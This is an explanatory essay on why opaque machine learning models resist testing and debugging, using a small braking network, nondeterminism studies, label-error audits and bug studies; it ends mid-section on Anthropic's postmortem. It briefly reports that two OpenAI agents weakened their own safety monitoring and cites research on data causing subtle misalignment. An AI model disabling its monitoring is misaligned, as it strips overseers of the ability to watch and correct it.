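# Why opaque machine learning systems can be tested only approximately, and what that means for product safety

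## What is a black box, and how is ordinary software checked?

The black-box problem, or opacity, is that people cannot say in meaningful terms why a machine learning model gives the output it does, even when they can see its code and every number inside it. A model is the part of a product that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a label or a steering command. Its weights, the numbers set by training on data, determine what it does. Companies now put such models into cars, medical devices and other products that can injure people or damage property when they go wrong.

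In engineering, a black box is any device that people know only by its inputs and outputs. The idea is relevant to safety because it affects quality assurance, the work of checking, before and after release, that a product does what it should. Software engineers developed their quality assurance methods for programs that people had written and could read, and several steps in those methods depend on someone reading the code.

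### How programmers test and debug

Checking starts from a specification, a statement of what the product should do that is precise enough to check against. The textbook chapter *Quality Assurance Basics* uses the example of a small function called next_date, which takes a date and returns the following day. The calendar is its specification. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. A test gives the function a date whose next day the tester already knows and compares the function's answer with the correct one. The chapter's tests make eight such comparisons, including 28 February 2024 (followed by 29 February) and 28 February 1900 (followed by 1 March).

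Suppose a programmer remembers only the first half of the rule and writes a line that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. Seven of the eight comparisons succeed. In the remaining one the function returns 29 February 1900, a day that never existed. The faulty line is a bug, which is a flaw in code, data, settings or weights that can make a product behave wrongly. The wrong date is a failure, an occasion on which the product does behave wrongly. (Testers also call a bug a fault or a defect, though "defect" has a separate meaning in product liability law.)

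A bug can sit in a program for years without causing a failure. Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* describes four steps from bug to failure. A programmer creates the bug, some input makes the computer execute it, the execution leaves a wrong value in the program's memory (Zeller calls this an "infection"), and the wrong value reaches the output, where someone can notice it. Each step can happen without the next. For 28 February 2024, the bad line runs and gives the right answer. For 10 March 1900, it wrongly marks the year as a leap year, but the function still returns 11 March because leap years don't affect which date follows a day in March.

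Debugging follows the chain backwards, from the failure to the bug. The *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), gives the usual steps as reproducing the failure, finding the bug and fixing it. The tester then repeats the case that failed and, preferably, reruns other cases to check that the fix hasn't broken anything. In the calendar example, the programmer enters 28 February 1900 again, sees that the leap-year mark is wrongly true, and traces the error to a single line. To prove that this line is the cause, the programmer has to change it and see the failure disappear. Zeller argues that only such an experiment can prove the cause, but also that in ordinary programs each failure can be traced to a wrong value and each wrong value to a bug. The ISTQB syllabus allows for failures with other causes, such as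 radiation disrupting the electronics.

The repair can also introduce an error. If a programmer adds "and 100 does not divide it" to the line, the program passes all eight comparisons but gets the year 2000 wrong. That was a leap year, and the old line handled it correctly. This is a regression, a case that worked before an update and fails after it. The tests miss it because none of them uses the year 2000. Measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests have executed, would not reveal it either, because the tests already run the leap-year line. A colleague who checked the line against the calendar rule would spot the omission at once.

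Reading code is itself a method of quality assurance. According to *Quality Assurance Basics*, formal inspections, in which several reviewers examine finished code in depth, find more bugs than any other method. They are also slow and expensive, and most companies have replaced them with a quick review of each change, which is only moderately good at finding bugs. Some tools automate part of the reading by scanning the code for suspicious patterns without running it. Formal verification proves mathematically that the code matches its specification.

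### How training makes a model

*Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (Felderer and Ramler, 2021) describes conventional development and machine learning as working in opposite directions. In conventional development, programmers start with rules and implement them. In machine learning, developers start with examples, and an algorithm searches for rules that connect the inputs to the right outputs. Developers usually don't know at the outset whether the algorithm will find adequate rules.

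To build a model that detects whether a camera image contains a pedestrian, for example, developers collect images, and people label each one with the correct answer. The developers then choose the form of the calculation. In a neural network, this is a long series of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers with simple non-linear steps between them. The numbers the network multiplies by are called weights. The developers also choose settings, such as the number of layers and the size of each correction to the weights during training. The weights typically start as random numbers, so the first outputs are useless.

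The training algorithm improves the weights a little at a time. It runs the model on some of the examples and computes one number, the loss L, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. For each weight w it works out the slope ∂L/∂w, which tells how fast the loss would rise if w rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η, the step size, is one of the settings. A toy model with a single weight makes the step concrete. Let the output be w times the input, with w = 2. For an input of 3 the label is 9, but the output is 6, so the squared error is 9. The slope is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a step size of 0.01 the weight moves to 2.18 and the output to 6.54, somewhat nearer to 9. Training a large network means repeating this correction over a great many examples, for millions or billions of weights at once. When the developers stop, they try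 the model on examples that played no part in training and, if the score is good enough, build the weights into the product.

For a model, "good enough" usually means reaching a set percentage. One sample test in *Quality Assurance Basics* passes a model if its accuracy on labelled data exceeds 0.9, whereas next_date fails if it returns a single wrong date. Felderer and Ramler point out that this fits badly with the conventional habit of treating every deviation as something to fix, because the developers of a model with 99% accuracy accept from the start that it will be wrong about once in a hundred runs.

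People do write a good deal of code to build the model, including the programs that prepare the data, the program that runs the training and the library of standard routines it uses. Engineers can read and test this code like any other software, but none of it describes a pedestrian. The information this model uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post is in its weights, whose values nobody chose.

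Tesla made this change inside one product. Version 12 of its driver-assistance software replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ code for city streets with a single neural network trained on millions of video clips, according to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Fortune (2025) dates the full switch, beyond city driving, to the end of September 2024. An engineer can search even 300,000 lines of code for the passage that deals with a given situation, but a neural network has no such passages.

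### Three forms of opacity

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three meanings of "opaque" as applied to machine learning. The first is secrecy, when a company or public body keeps its system to itself. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when its owner publishes it. The third is a mismatch between training, which optimises in a very large number of dimensions, and how people reason.

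Each weight counts as one dimension in this sense. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single number, and nothing in the basic procedure favours a solution that divides into steps a person could name. A driver explaining why they braked gives a reason or two, such as someone at the kerb starting to move. The model's output combines a huge number of small contributions, and the same weight may contribute to identifying a pedestrian, a shadow and a road sign.

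Disclosure can end secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for illiteracy, but neither helps with the mismatch. The manufacturer's own engineers face it even with access to all the weights, which is why it weakens the manufacturer's own quality assurance. Secrecy matters again in litigation, where an injured person may need evidence that only the manufacturer holds.

*On the opacity of deep neural networks* (2024) refines Burrell's account by distinguishing the opacity of inference (how this input led to this output) from the opacity of training (how the data led to these weights). It also says that, in a sense, such networks are not opaque at all. That seems right as far as the arithmetic goes, since anyone who has the weights can repeat every multiplication. But people lack a description of the arithmetic that would let them judge it or predict what the model will do with the next image.

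More capable models have not removed the difficulty, and asking them for their reasons does not reliably solve it. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that a running copy of the language model Opus 4.8 lacks insight into its own machinery too. According to the post, opacity will spread, because organisations that use language models in administration, design and production will replace steps that people could once examine.

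### What testing cannot show, even for ordinary software

Conventional programs are still not fully tested. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, would take more than 10,000 years at tens of microseconds each. Any sample that a tester can run is a negligible part of the total and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra therefore wrote that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". ISTQB lists this first among its seven principles of testing.

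Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying every one, and that tests do establish the absence of bugs for the inputs they cover. A computer could quickly run next_date on every day within 10,000 years of today, some 7.3 million dates, if it had the right answers to compare with. Few products have so few possible inputs, and the chance of a bug also grows with the number of components. Dijkstra reckoned that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. A program with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, would have about a 37% chance of being correct.

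Models, like ordinary software, have too many possible inputs to test them all, and Felderer and Ramler say that testing models is no different in this respect. The numbers are larger for models, since even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 2^6272 possible versions. But a tester who cannot get through 2^54 cases is hardly worse off with 2^6272, so the number of inputs cannot be what sets models apart.

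Dijkstra wrote in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) that testing is the only thing we can do as long as we regard a mechanism as a black box, and that we therefore must not regard it as one. The programmer has to study the internal structure and work out from it that if certain cases succeed, all the others must succeed too. His *Structured programming* concludes that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program text.

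Once the programmer has repaired next_date properly, reading the code can greatly reduce the number of tests it needs. The year affects the length of February only through whether it is divisible by 4, 100 and 400, which leaves four kinds of year. One year of each kind makes 1,462 dates. Someone who has read the code, and has checked that it uses the year for nothing else except to add one on 31 December, can test those dates and conclude that every other date will work. Someone who can only run the program cannot conclude this, because it might contain a line that goes wrong on 17 October 2391, however many other dates it gets right.

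A neural network gives people far less to reason from than a conventional program does. Its program text, in Dijkstra's sense, is a fairly short routine of multiplications and additions, and it is identical for a good model and a dangerous one with the same layout. The models differ in their weights, and people cannot in general tell from the weights that success on one image guarantees success on another. This opacity adds to the ordinary limits of testing because it largely confines testers to sampling, whereas someone reading a conventional program can use its code to reason from a few tests to many untested cases.

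The contrast is one of degree, because large conventional programs are also hard to understand. Dijkstra admitted that the amount of reasoning they require often becomes excessive, and Zeller counted 42,991 variables in a single snapshot of the GNU C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Dijkstra proposed that programmers write only "intellectually manageable" programs, whose structure keeps the reasoning short. Many working programmers fall short of that discipline, but they could follow it. Ordinary training has no equivalent, because nobody writes the learned rules and could therefore make them clearer by writing them differently.

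## If every calculation can be recorded, why can a failure not be traced to its cause?

A neural network is opaque, but an engineer who has its weights and the input can record or repeat every step of the arithmetic. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) repeated the arithmetic of a small language model, a network that produces text. Cankaya's program ran on an ordinary processor and reproduced, bit for bit, the values that graphics chips (GPUs) had computed inside the model.

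Such a record can show a step the computer carried out incorrectly, for example because of a compiler bug like the one at Anthropic. But a model can also give a wrong output when the computer carried out every step correctly. Even a complete and accurate record then contains no step that an engineer can identify as the mistake.

### A network that fails to brake

A network with six weights is enough to show this. Suppose a car's camera system supplies two numbers between 0 and 1. The number x1 measures how clearly the image shows an upright shape, and x2 measures how dark the background is. The network computes two intermediate values and a score:

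h1 = max(0, 1.2·x1 − 0.8·x2)

h2 = max(0, −0.5·x1 + x2)

score = h1 − 0.6·h2

The car brakes if the score is above 0.3. The "max" replaces a negative result with zero, and is the simple non-linear step between layers. (Two of the six weights equal 1, so they don't appear in the formulas.)

One night a pedestrian is standing in the road, and both inputs are 0.9. The full record of the run is short:

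- h1 = 1.08 − 0.72 = 0.36
- h2 = −0.45 + 0.9 = 0.45
- score = 0.36 − 0.27 = 0.09

The score is below 0.3 and the car does not brake. All the arithmetic is right.

An engineer working backwards from the failure, as Zeller describes, sees that the score is too low, so h1 may be too low or h2 too high. The engineer cannot determine which from the specification. It requires the car to brake for pedestrians but includes no requirement for h1, because training produced h1 and nobody decided what it should measure.

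Zeller's test for a cause, changing the suspect and seeing whether the failure disappears, does not help either, because no single weight is the bug. If an engineer raises 1.2 to 1.5, the score rises to 0.36 and the car brakes. Changing −0.8 to −0.5 has the same effect, and so does changing −0.6 to 0. A suitable change to any one of the six weights repairs this case, as does a lower braking threshold.

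The three repairs agree on the image that failed, but they are not equivalent. This table gives the scores for that image and two others, with x1 and x2 in brackets:

| Version of the network | The failed image (0.9, 0.9) | A slightly darker background (0.9, 1.0) | A fainter shape, lighter background (0.5, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| 1.2 becomes 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
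| −0.8 becomes −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| −0.6 becomes 0 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Against a slightly darker background, all three repaired networks fail again. For the fainter shape, two brake and the third does not. The networks should brake if the shape is a person but not if it is a lamp post, and the record of the failed run does not help determine which it is.

Compare a program in which someone has written the rules:

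upright = (x1 > 0.5)

dark = (x2 > 0.5)

pedestrian = upright and not dark

brake = pedestrian

For the same image, the record lists upright as true, dark as true, pedestrian as false and brake as false. The first two values are correct, because the image shows an upright shape against a dark background. The third is wrong, because there is a pedestrian. The search therefore ends at the line that computed the third value. Perhaps a programmer added "and not dark" to stop the car braking for shadows, but the line still conflicts with a specification that covers night as well as day.

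A programmer could also make this program brake by patching the last line, for instance, but a reader can tell a patch from a correction because each line has a stated meaning. Neither h1 nor the weights that produce it have a stated meaning, so a reader can't tell whether a change to those weights is a correction or a patch.

### From six weights to billions

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives a rule of thumb of about two operations per weight for each token. The two operations are one multiplication and one addition (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). A model with 70 billion weights therefore performs roughly 140 billion operations per token. A person checking one operation a second would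 need more than 4,000 years to check the operations for one token.

The rule is approximate because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, so the count is lower for them.

Programmers debug ordinary programs that run through billions of steps without reading each one, so the number of steps is not the main obstacle. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2019), points out that most code is already divided into functions, each with a specific task and a known type of output. If a function has returned the right result, the programmer can usually skip everything inside it. An engineer can also divide a neural network's record into layers, but has no specification of what the seventeenth layer should have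 produced for this image.

The layers are hard to read partly because of distributed representation. In the rule-based program, the variable "upright" holds one fact about the image. In a neural network, one fact may be spread over many units (a unit is an intermediate value such as h1), and each unit may contribute to many facts. Two units can illustrate this:

u1 = x1 + x2

u2 = x1 − x2

Later layers can still recover both x1, which is half the sum of the units, and x2, which is half their difference. But an engineer who sees only that u1 is 0.9 cannot tell whether the camera has picked up an upright shape on a light background (x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0) or a dark background with no upright shape (x1 = 0, x2 = 0.9). To distinguish them, the engineer also needs u2, which is 0.9 in the first case and −0.9 in the second. In a real network the pattern may involve thousands of units, and engineers are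 given neither the formulas nor the names of the facts. Changing u1 also affects what later layers receive about both the shape and the background.

Creel gives an example from Google, where researchers had a network that recognised objects in photographs. They generated images to match what it had learned to label as a dumbbell. The images showed dumbbells, but also the arms of people lifting them. The researchers suspected that none of the network's training photographs showed a dumbbell without an arm.

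So they could state the fault in plain words, which engineers usually cannot do, and find out which units responded to an arm, a dumbbell or both. But Creel says it is hard to work out which part to modify, because groups of units have "fuzzy modularity". Researchers therefore tend to retrain the network on different pictures, such as dumbbells without arms. Other methods for reading a model's internals now exist, but the record of a run does not sort the units into meaningful parts.

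### Why a run may not repeat

Debugging normally starts with reproducing the failure, and even this can be difficult with a model. One reason is that language models usually choose each token partly at random, by design, favouring the more probable ones. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that engineers can make the random choices repeatable by fixing the "seed", the number from which the computer generates them. They can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. Even then, rounding may cause the output to vary.

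Computers store most of the numbers in a model in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. Adding 1000 and 4 first gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but each output of a layer is a sum of many products, so small differences of this kind are common.

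Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation mainly to changes in batch size. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore get a different answer when the server is busy, and the user has no way of knowing how many other requests are in the batch. Many engineers give a different explanation, which is that the order of addition could depend on which part of the chip finishes first during parallel processing.

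Thinking Machines Lab sent one large language model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. These routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model.

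A tiny rounding difference can change which token a language model picks when two options are nearly tied, and every token after that can then change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason at length before answering, rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy. In the braking network, rounding could matter only if the score was almost exactly 0.3.

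Hardware has a similar effect. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven test calculations on three types of Nvidia chip, using an existing method that reduces rounding error. The three chips did not all give identical results on any of the seven, although the differences were at most about five millionths of the output's scale. The team then fixed the order of the additions, and all three chips gave results identical to the last bit on every test. The tests covered the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation, but not every operation it performs.

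A car that runs its model on its own computer doesn't batch its inputs with other users' requests, so the Feynman problem need not arise. The hardware problem may still arise if engineers replay a recorded drive on a different type of chip.

Engineers can solve most of the problem of repeating a run exactly. Cankaya found that runs on unmodified software repeated exactly as long as the chip type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between chips stayed the same. The exceptions were a few routines that add results in whatever order they arrive. Of these conditions, only the batch size normally changes while a system is running, and recording it takes one extra whole number for each pass through the model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) likewise treats exact repetition as a "tractable engineering problem" rather than a fundamental limit.

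A failure that cannot be reproduced is harder to investigate, but that difficulty is separate from opacity. The braking network produces 0.09 every time an engineer replays the run, yet after a hundred replays the engineer still has not found a faulty step.

### Which kind of transparency is missing?

Creel divides transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with the hardware and data used. People can have one without the others. When cosmic rays corrupt the data from a telescope carried by a balloon, for example, the scientists may understand the algorithm and the code perfectly and still need details of that run to find the problem.

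A good recording gives engineers run transparency for a model. They also have some structural transparency, since they know the code and can follow an image through a small network from unit to unit. Creel argues that this does not amount to understanding, because a map of thousands of tiny, simple parts does not show how much each contributes to the result. People still lack functional transparency, because they know the algorithm that trained the network but not the one that the network learned.

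The braking network is small enough to have all three, which makes it possible to see what functional transparency would add. For the image that failed, both intermediate values are above zero, so the "max" steps change nothing and the three formulas collapse into one:

score = 1.2·x1 − 0.8·x2 − 0.6·(−0.5·x1 + x2) = 1.5·x1 − 1.4·x2

A person can use this explanation. A dark background counts against braking almost as strongly as an upright shape counts in favour of it. The fault is in that balance, which depends on several weights at once. The formula also predicts failures that nobody has tested. With a background darkness of 0.9, the car would brake only if x1 exceeded 1.04, but x1 cannot be higher than 1, so the car will never brake for anyone against a background that dark.

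The method stops being practical as networks grow. Each unit's "max" step is either active or at zero, and each combination of these states has its own formula. Two units allow up to 4 combinations, but 300 units allow up to 2^300, a number with 91 digits. An engineer can still work out the formula for one image, but it holds only for images that produce the same combination. It also has a separate coefficient for each pixel, whereas the small network had one for "upright shape" and one for "dark background". In October 2026 OpenAI could describe how two of its AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring but had no "satisfying explanation" of why, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

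Programs written by people can lack functional transparency as well. Creel discusses climate models, which scientists assemble from many smaller models and hold together with local fixes that have no basis in theory. After enough of these fixes, nobody can say exactly which algorithm the whole program carries out. Errors can also go unnoticed in widely used code. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same calculation in two standard cosmology packages and discovered coding errors that other cosmologists didn't know about. They could then search the code for those errors, however long that took.

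### Is inscrutability a fallacy?

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that discussions of opaque systems focus too much on mechanism. Kroll holds that no computer system is wholly inscrutable, because people can always ask what its makers wanted it to do, which alternatives they considered and why they judged it good enough. People can also measure its inputs, outputs and effects. A company that deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and outsiders can demand the reasons. Kroll calls it malpractice if the company has none. When the people affected by a system lack this information, it is usually because someone has the power to withhold it.

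Kroll is equally strict about runs that don't repeat exactly, and blames them on poor engineering. The later work on batches and chips largely supports this, although making runs repeat exactly can slow them down.

Measuring outcomes can reveal a lot. Kroll's example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone under arrest will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with what happened later and found that the tool wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. ProPublica did not need to trace the calculation behind any individual score.

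Both approaches would help with the braking network. Its design records might show that the developers collected very few night-time images, or that they chose the threshold of 0.3 to avoid unnecessary braking. Tests on a thousand pedestrians, half of them at night, would show that the car misses people against dark backgrounds. A manufacturer that had neither kept such records nor run such tests would have little excuse. The records and test results would probably be more useful to a regulator than a record of every multiplication.

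Design records and measurements do not fully explain why a self-driving car failed to brake for a pedestrian. The records describe the rule the developers wanted, which was to brake for pedestrians. In a failure, the rule the network learned differs from the intended one, and the records cannot show where else the two differ. Measurements show differences only in the cases that someone has measured. If the developers suspect that a shortage of night-time images caused the failure, they can add more and retrain the network, but this changes all the weights together. The car may then brake for the pedestrian it missed, without anyone knowing what rule has replaced the old one.

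Kroll concedes that learned systems are generally difficult to understand mechanistically, that audits cannot guarantee to uncover how a system works, and that the question of how to test machine learning systems from the inside is "far from settled". Kroll's strongest argument is that a company cannot excuse a failure by saying that its model is a black box, because the company chose to use one.

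## Where do the bugs in a machine learning product lie?

People cannot point to a faulty line in a model's weights, but the weights are only one part of a product. Its developers also chose settings, collected data and wrote or borrowed code, all of which they can read. Ron Schmelzer argued in *How Do You Test AI Systems?* (Forbes, 2020) that testers should concentrate on the data.

Schmelzer concluded by elimination that the bugs lie in the training data. Developers rarely write a training algorithm themselves, and instead call one from a library that other people have already tested. It should work, because "there's just one way to do the math". Developers check the settings by validation, which means training a model on part of the data and scoring it on the rest. In k-fold cross-validation, for example, they might divide the data into five parts and train five times, each time holding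 back a different part. That leaves the training data, which may contain errors or lack situations that occur in use. The code that connects the model to the rest of the product also needs tests, but Schmelzer counts these as tests of the systems that use the model.

A model can pass all these checks and still fail after release. According to Schmelzer, the cause is almost always bad input data or a mismatch between the training data and the real world. Developers therefore must keep testing while customers are using the product, and may have to train a new model on new data.

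Schmelzer treats AI projects differently because their data keeps growing and changing. The article never mentions that people cannot interpret a model's weights, and it gives no figures to support "almost always". If the bugs are in data that anyone can read, it isn't obvious why the search for them should be only approximate. The reasons depend on how an error in the data or code affects the model's output.

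### Wrong and missing labels

Schmelzer is right that data needs checking. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten collections that researchers commonly use to test models. An algorithm flagged doubtful-looking labels, and five people judged each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where they judged only a sample. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. That came to at least 3.3% of all labels on average, and 5.8% in the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

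These figures were minimums, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had a trained team label the same ImageNet images from scratch, and put the share of wrong labels at about 12%. They also revised some of the class definitions, so their figure and the earlier one for ImageNet don't measure quite the same thing. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, and a non-expert could hardly tell the two snakes apart. The team confirmed the species by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

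Volkov and colleagues had expected to write the instructions once, but they had to revise their definitions repeatedly because annotators kept finding cases that the instructions didn't settle, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. A label can be checked only against a definition, and many classes lacked an adequate one.

In street scenes, the usual labelling error is an object that nobody labelled. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled two collections of such scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. In KITTI they found unlabelled objects equal in number to 57% of the original labels. Much of this was deliberate, because KITTI's makers had marked some regions to be ignored. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators identified with high confidence, Penquitt and colleagues found missing objects equal to 2.4% of the original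 labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate.

A missing label can do harm in both training and testing. If the model detects an unlabelled pedestrian during training, the loss goes up, and the next weight update pushes the model towards ignoring such people. If the label is missing from a test image, a correct detection counts as a false alarm.

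Rechecking the labels reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. In the KITTI pedestrian work, automatic methods missed up to 66% of the label errors. Penquitt and colleagues used at least 11 annotators per object, but experts who reviewed a sample of their new KITTI labels found that 11.6% of the visible objects were still missing.

Sometimes the model's answer is right and the bug is in the test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited 152 cases from three sets of physics questions. They attributed 148 to faulty questions or grading and four to the models. After the researchers removed the flawed questions and corrected the grading, the models' average scores rose by 46 percentage points. A developer who trusted the original scores could have spent months looking for faults the models didn't have.

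### When the data does not match its use

RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages, has several of these problems. Researchers use it to compare models that sort documents into 16 types, such as letters, invoices and CVs. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed the whole collection and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Among letters the figure was 31.3%.

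Yet the best published score on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%. If 10.5% of the test labels are wrong, as in the whole collection, a model that classified every page correctly would score only 89.5%. A model that scores 98.8% disagrees with 1.2% of the labels, so it must reproduce the wrong label on at least 9.3% of the pages (10.5 − 1.2), which is nearly nine-tenths of the mislabeled pages.

A model can do this if it has learned the same mistakes from the training pages. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. They also found that models could use the documents' origin as a shortcut. All the documents come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and 92% of the pages carry an identification code from the litigation. A classifier given only features of these codes chose the right document type 69% of the time, compared with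 about 6% for guessing. A leading model's score fell by 11 percentage points when the researchers removed the codes.

Letters and invoices from other sources don't carry tobacco litigation codes. This is the kind of mismatch Schmelzer had in mind. It is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Models that use only the image of the page lost 16 to 28 points on documents from other sources, while models that use the text lost 3 to 4.

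Validation on the original collection could not have revealed the problem. Cross-validation holds back a different part of the data each time, but every part contains the same codes and the same kinds of wrong label, so the shortcut improves the score.

When Larson and Leach corrected all the flaws in RVL-CDIP and retrained 13 models, the scores rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. The wrong labels had probably lowered the scores by more than the duplicates and codes had raised them. A single accuracy figure combines these effects, so a developer can't tell from it which of them are present.

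Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave.

### Bugs in the code

Schmelzer's case for leaving library code alone is much weaker, because it depends on the code doing what it is supposed to do, and often the code doesn't. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs in five programs that run trained language models. In 184 cases, programmers had implemented an algorithm incorrectly. In one of the programs, vLLM, an error in calculating the representation of each token's position in the text caused the model to produce unexpected words.

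Over 35% of the bugs in that study did not crash the program. Such bugs are harder to notice, and they are common in other machine learning software too. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, has a compiler that rewrites a model's calculations to make them faster. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 296 high-priority bug reports from one year. In 57 of them (19%), the compiler had made a model give wrong outputs without any error message. The researchers then tried five existing testing tools on a set of such bugs, and together the tools found only about a third.

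Bugs can also spoil or slow training without stopping it. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 88 such errors in *Training with Confidence*. They traced 32% to the developers' own code and another 32% to the training framework, the library that Schmelzer would have them trust. Mathematical routines and hardware accounted for 12% each, and the compiler for 8%. In one case, a programmer had left out the command that clears the old slopes before each correction, so slopes from earlier examples were added to the new ones.

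One of these errors affected BLOOM-176B, a language model that the company Hugging Face trained in 2022. Training took three and a half months on 384 GPUs. The engineers divided most layers between GPUs but kept a full copy of certain small layers on each one. These copies were supposed to stay identical. However, a bug in the library routine that limited the size of corrections to the weights made it skip the copied layers on every GPU except the first, so the copies slowly diverged. The loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed the problem after 10 days, while investigating something else, and needed 9 more days to repair the weights.

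Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that looks for this kind of error directly. It extracts rules from working training programs, such as "these copies must be identical" or "each update must change the weights", and checks them while another program runs. In a test on 20 real errors, TrainCheck detected 18 within one round of corrections, while monitors that watched the loss and accuracy detected two.

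Engineers at ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, had a similar problem with a model they were training on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, an alarm went off. Experts spent five days repeating experiments and found nothing. The bug was in a routine whose result depended on which of several parallel operations finished first, and which occasionally corrupted a few numbers. The first such error changed the loss by about 0.00001.

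*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool ByteDance now uses for such cases. It compares a suspect training run with a reference run, bit by bit, and reports the first operation at which they differ. This is a practical use for the exact repetition that Cankaya and others have worked on. The tool has helped diagnose 20 bugs, in minutes instead of days.

The chips can be faulty. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 GPUs that had silently miscalculated during training at ByteDance. Some passed general stress tests and failed only on particular training data. In the team's experience, standard tests missed over 60% of defective devices.

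None of these studies shows that code causes more failures than data does. The researchers collected most of their cases from places where programmers report trouble with code, and people rarely report data faults such as mislabelled photographs there. The same caution applies to Humbatova and colleagues' *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), which later researchers often use as a starting point. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), Humbatova's team read 1,059 online posts and bug reports, interviewed 20 developers and identified 92 types of fault. That number casts some doubt on the claim that the code needs little testing, but it doesn't measure how often each type causes a failure in use.

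Code can also affect a model's accuracy even when it is correct. RVL-CDIP contains only images, so a model that uses the words on a page needs a separate text-recognition program to extract them first. When Larson and Leach changed only this program, accuracy shifted by 4.1 to 8.3 points. By comparison, successive versions of LayoutLM, a leading model, differ by less than one point.

### How ordinary bugs escaped notice at Anthropic

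In August 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Engineers had difficulty telling the first complaints from normal user feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the software and servers that run the model.

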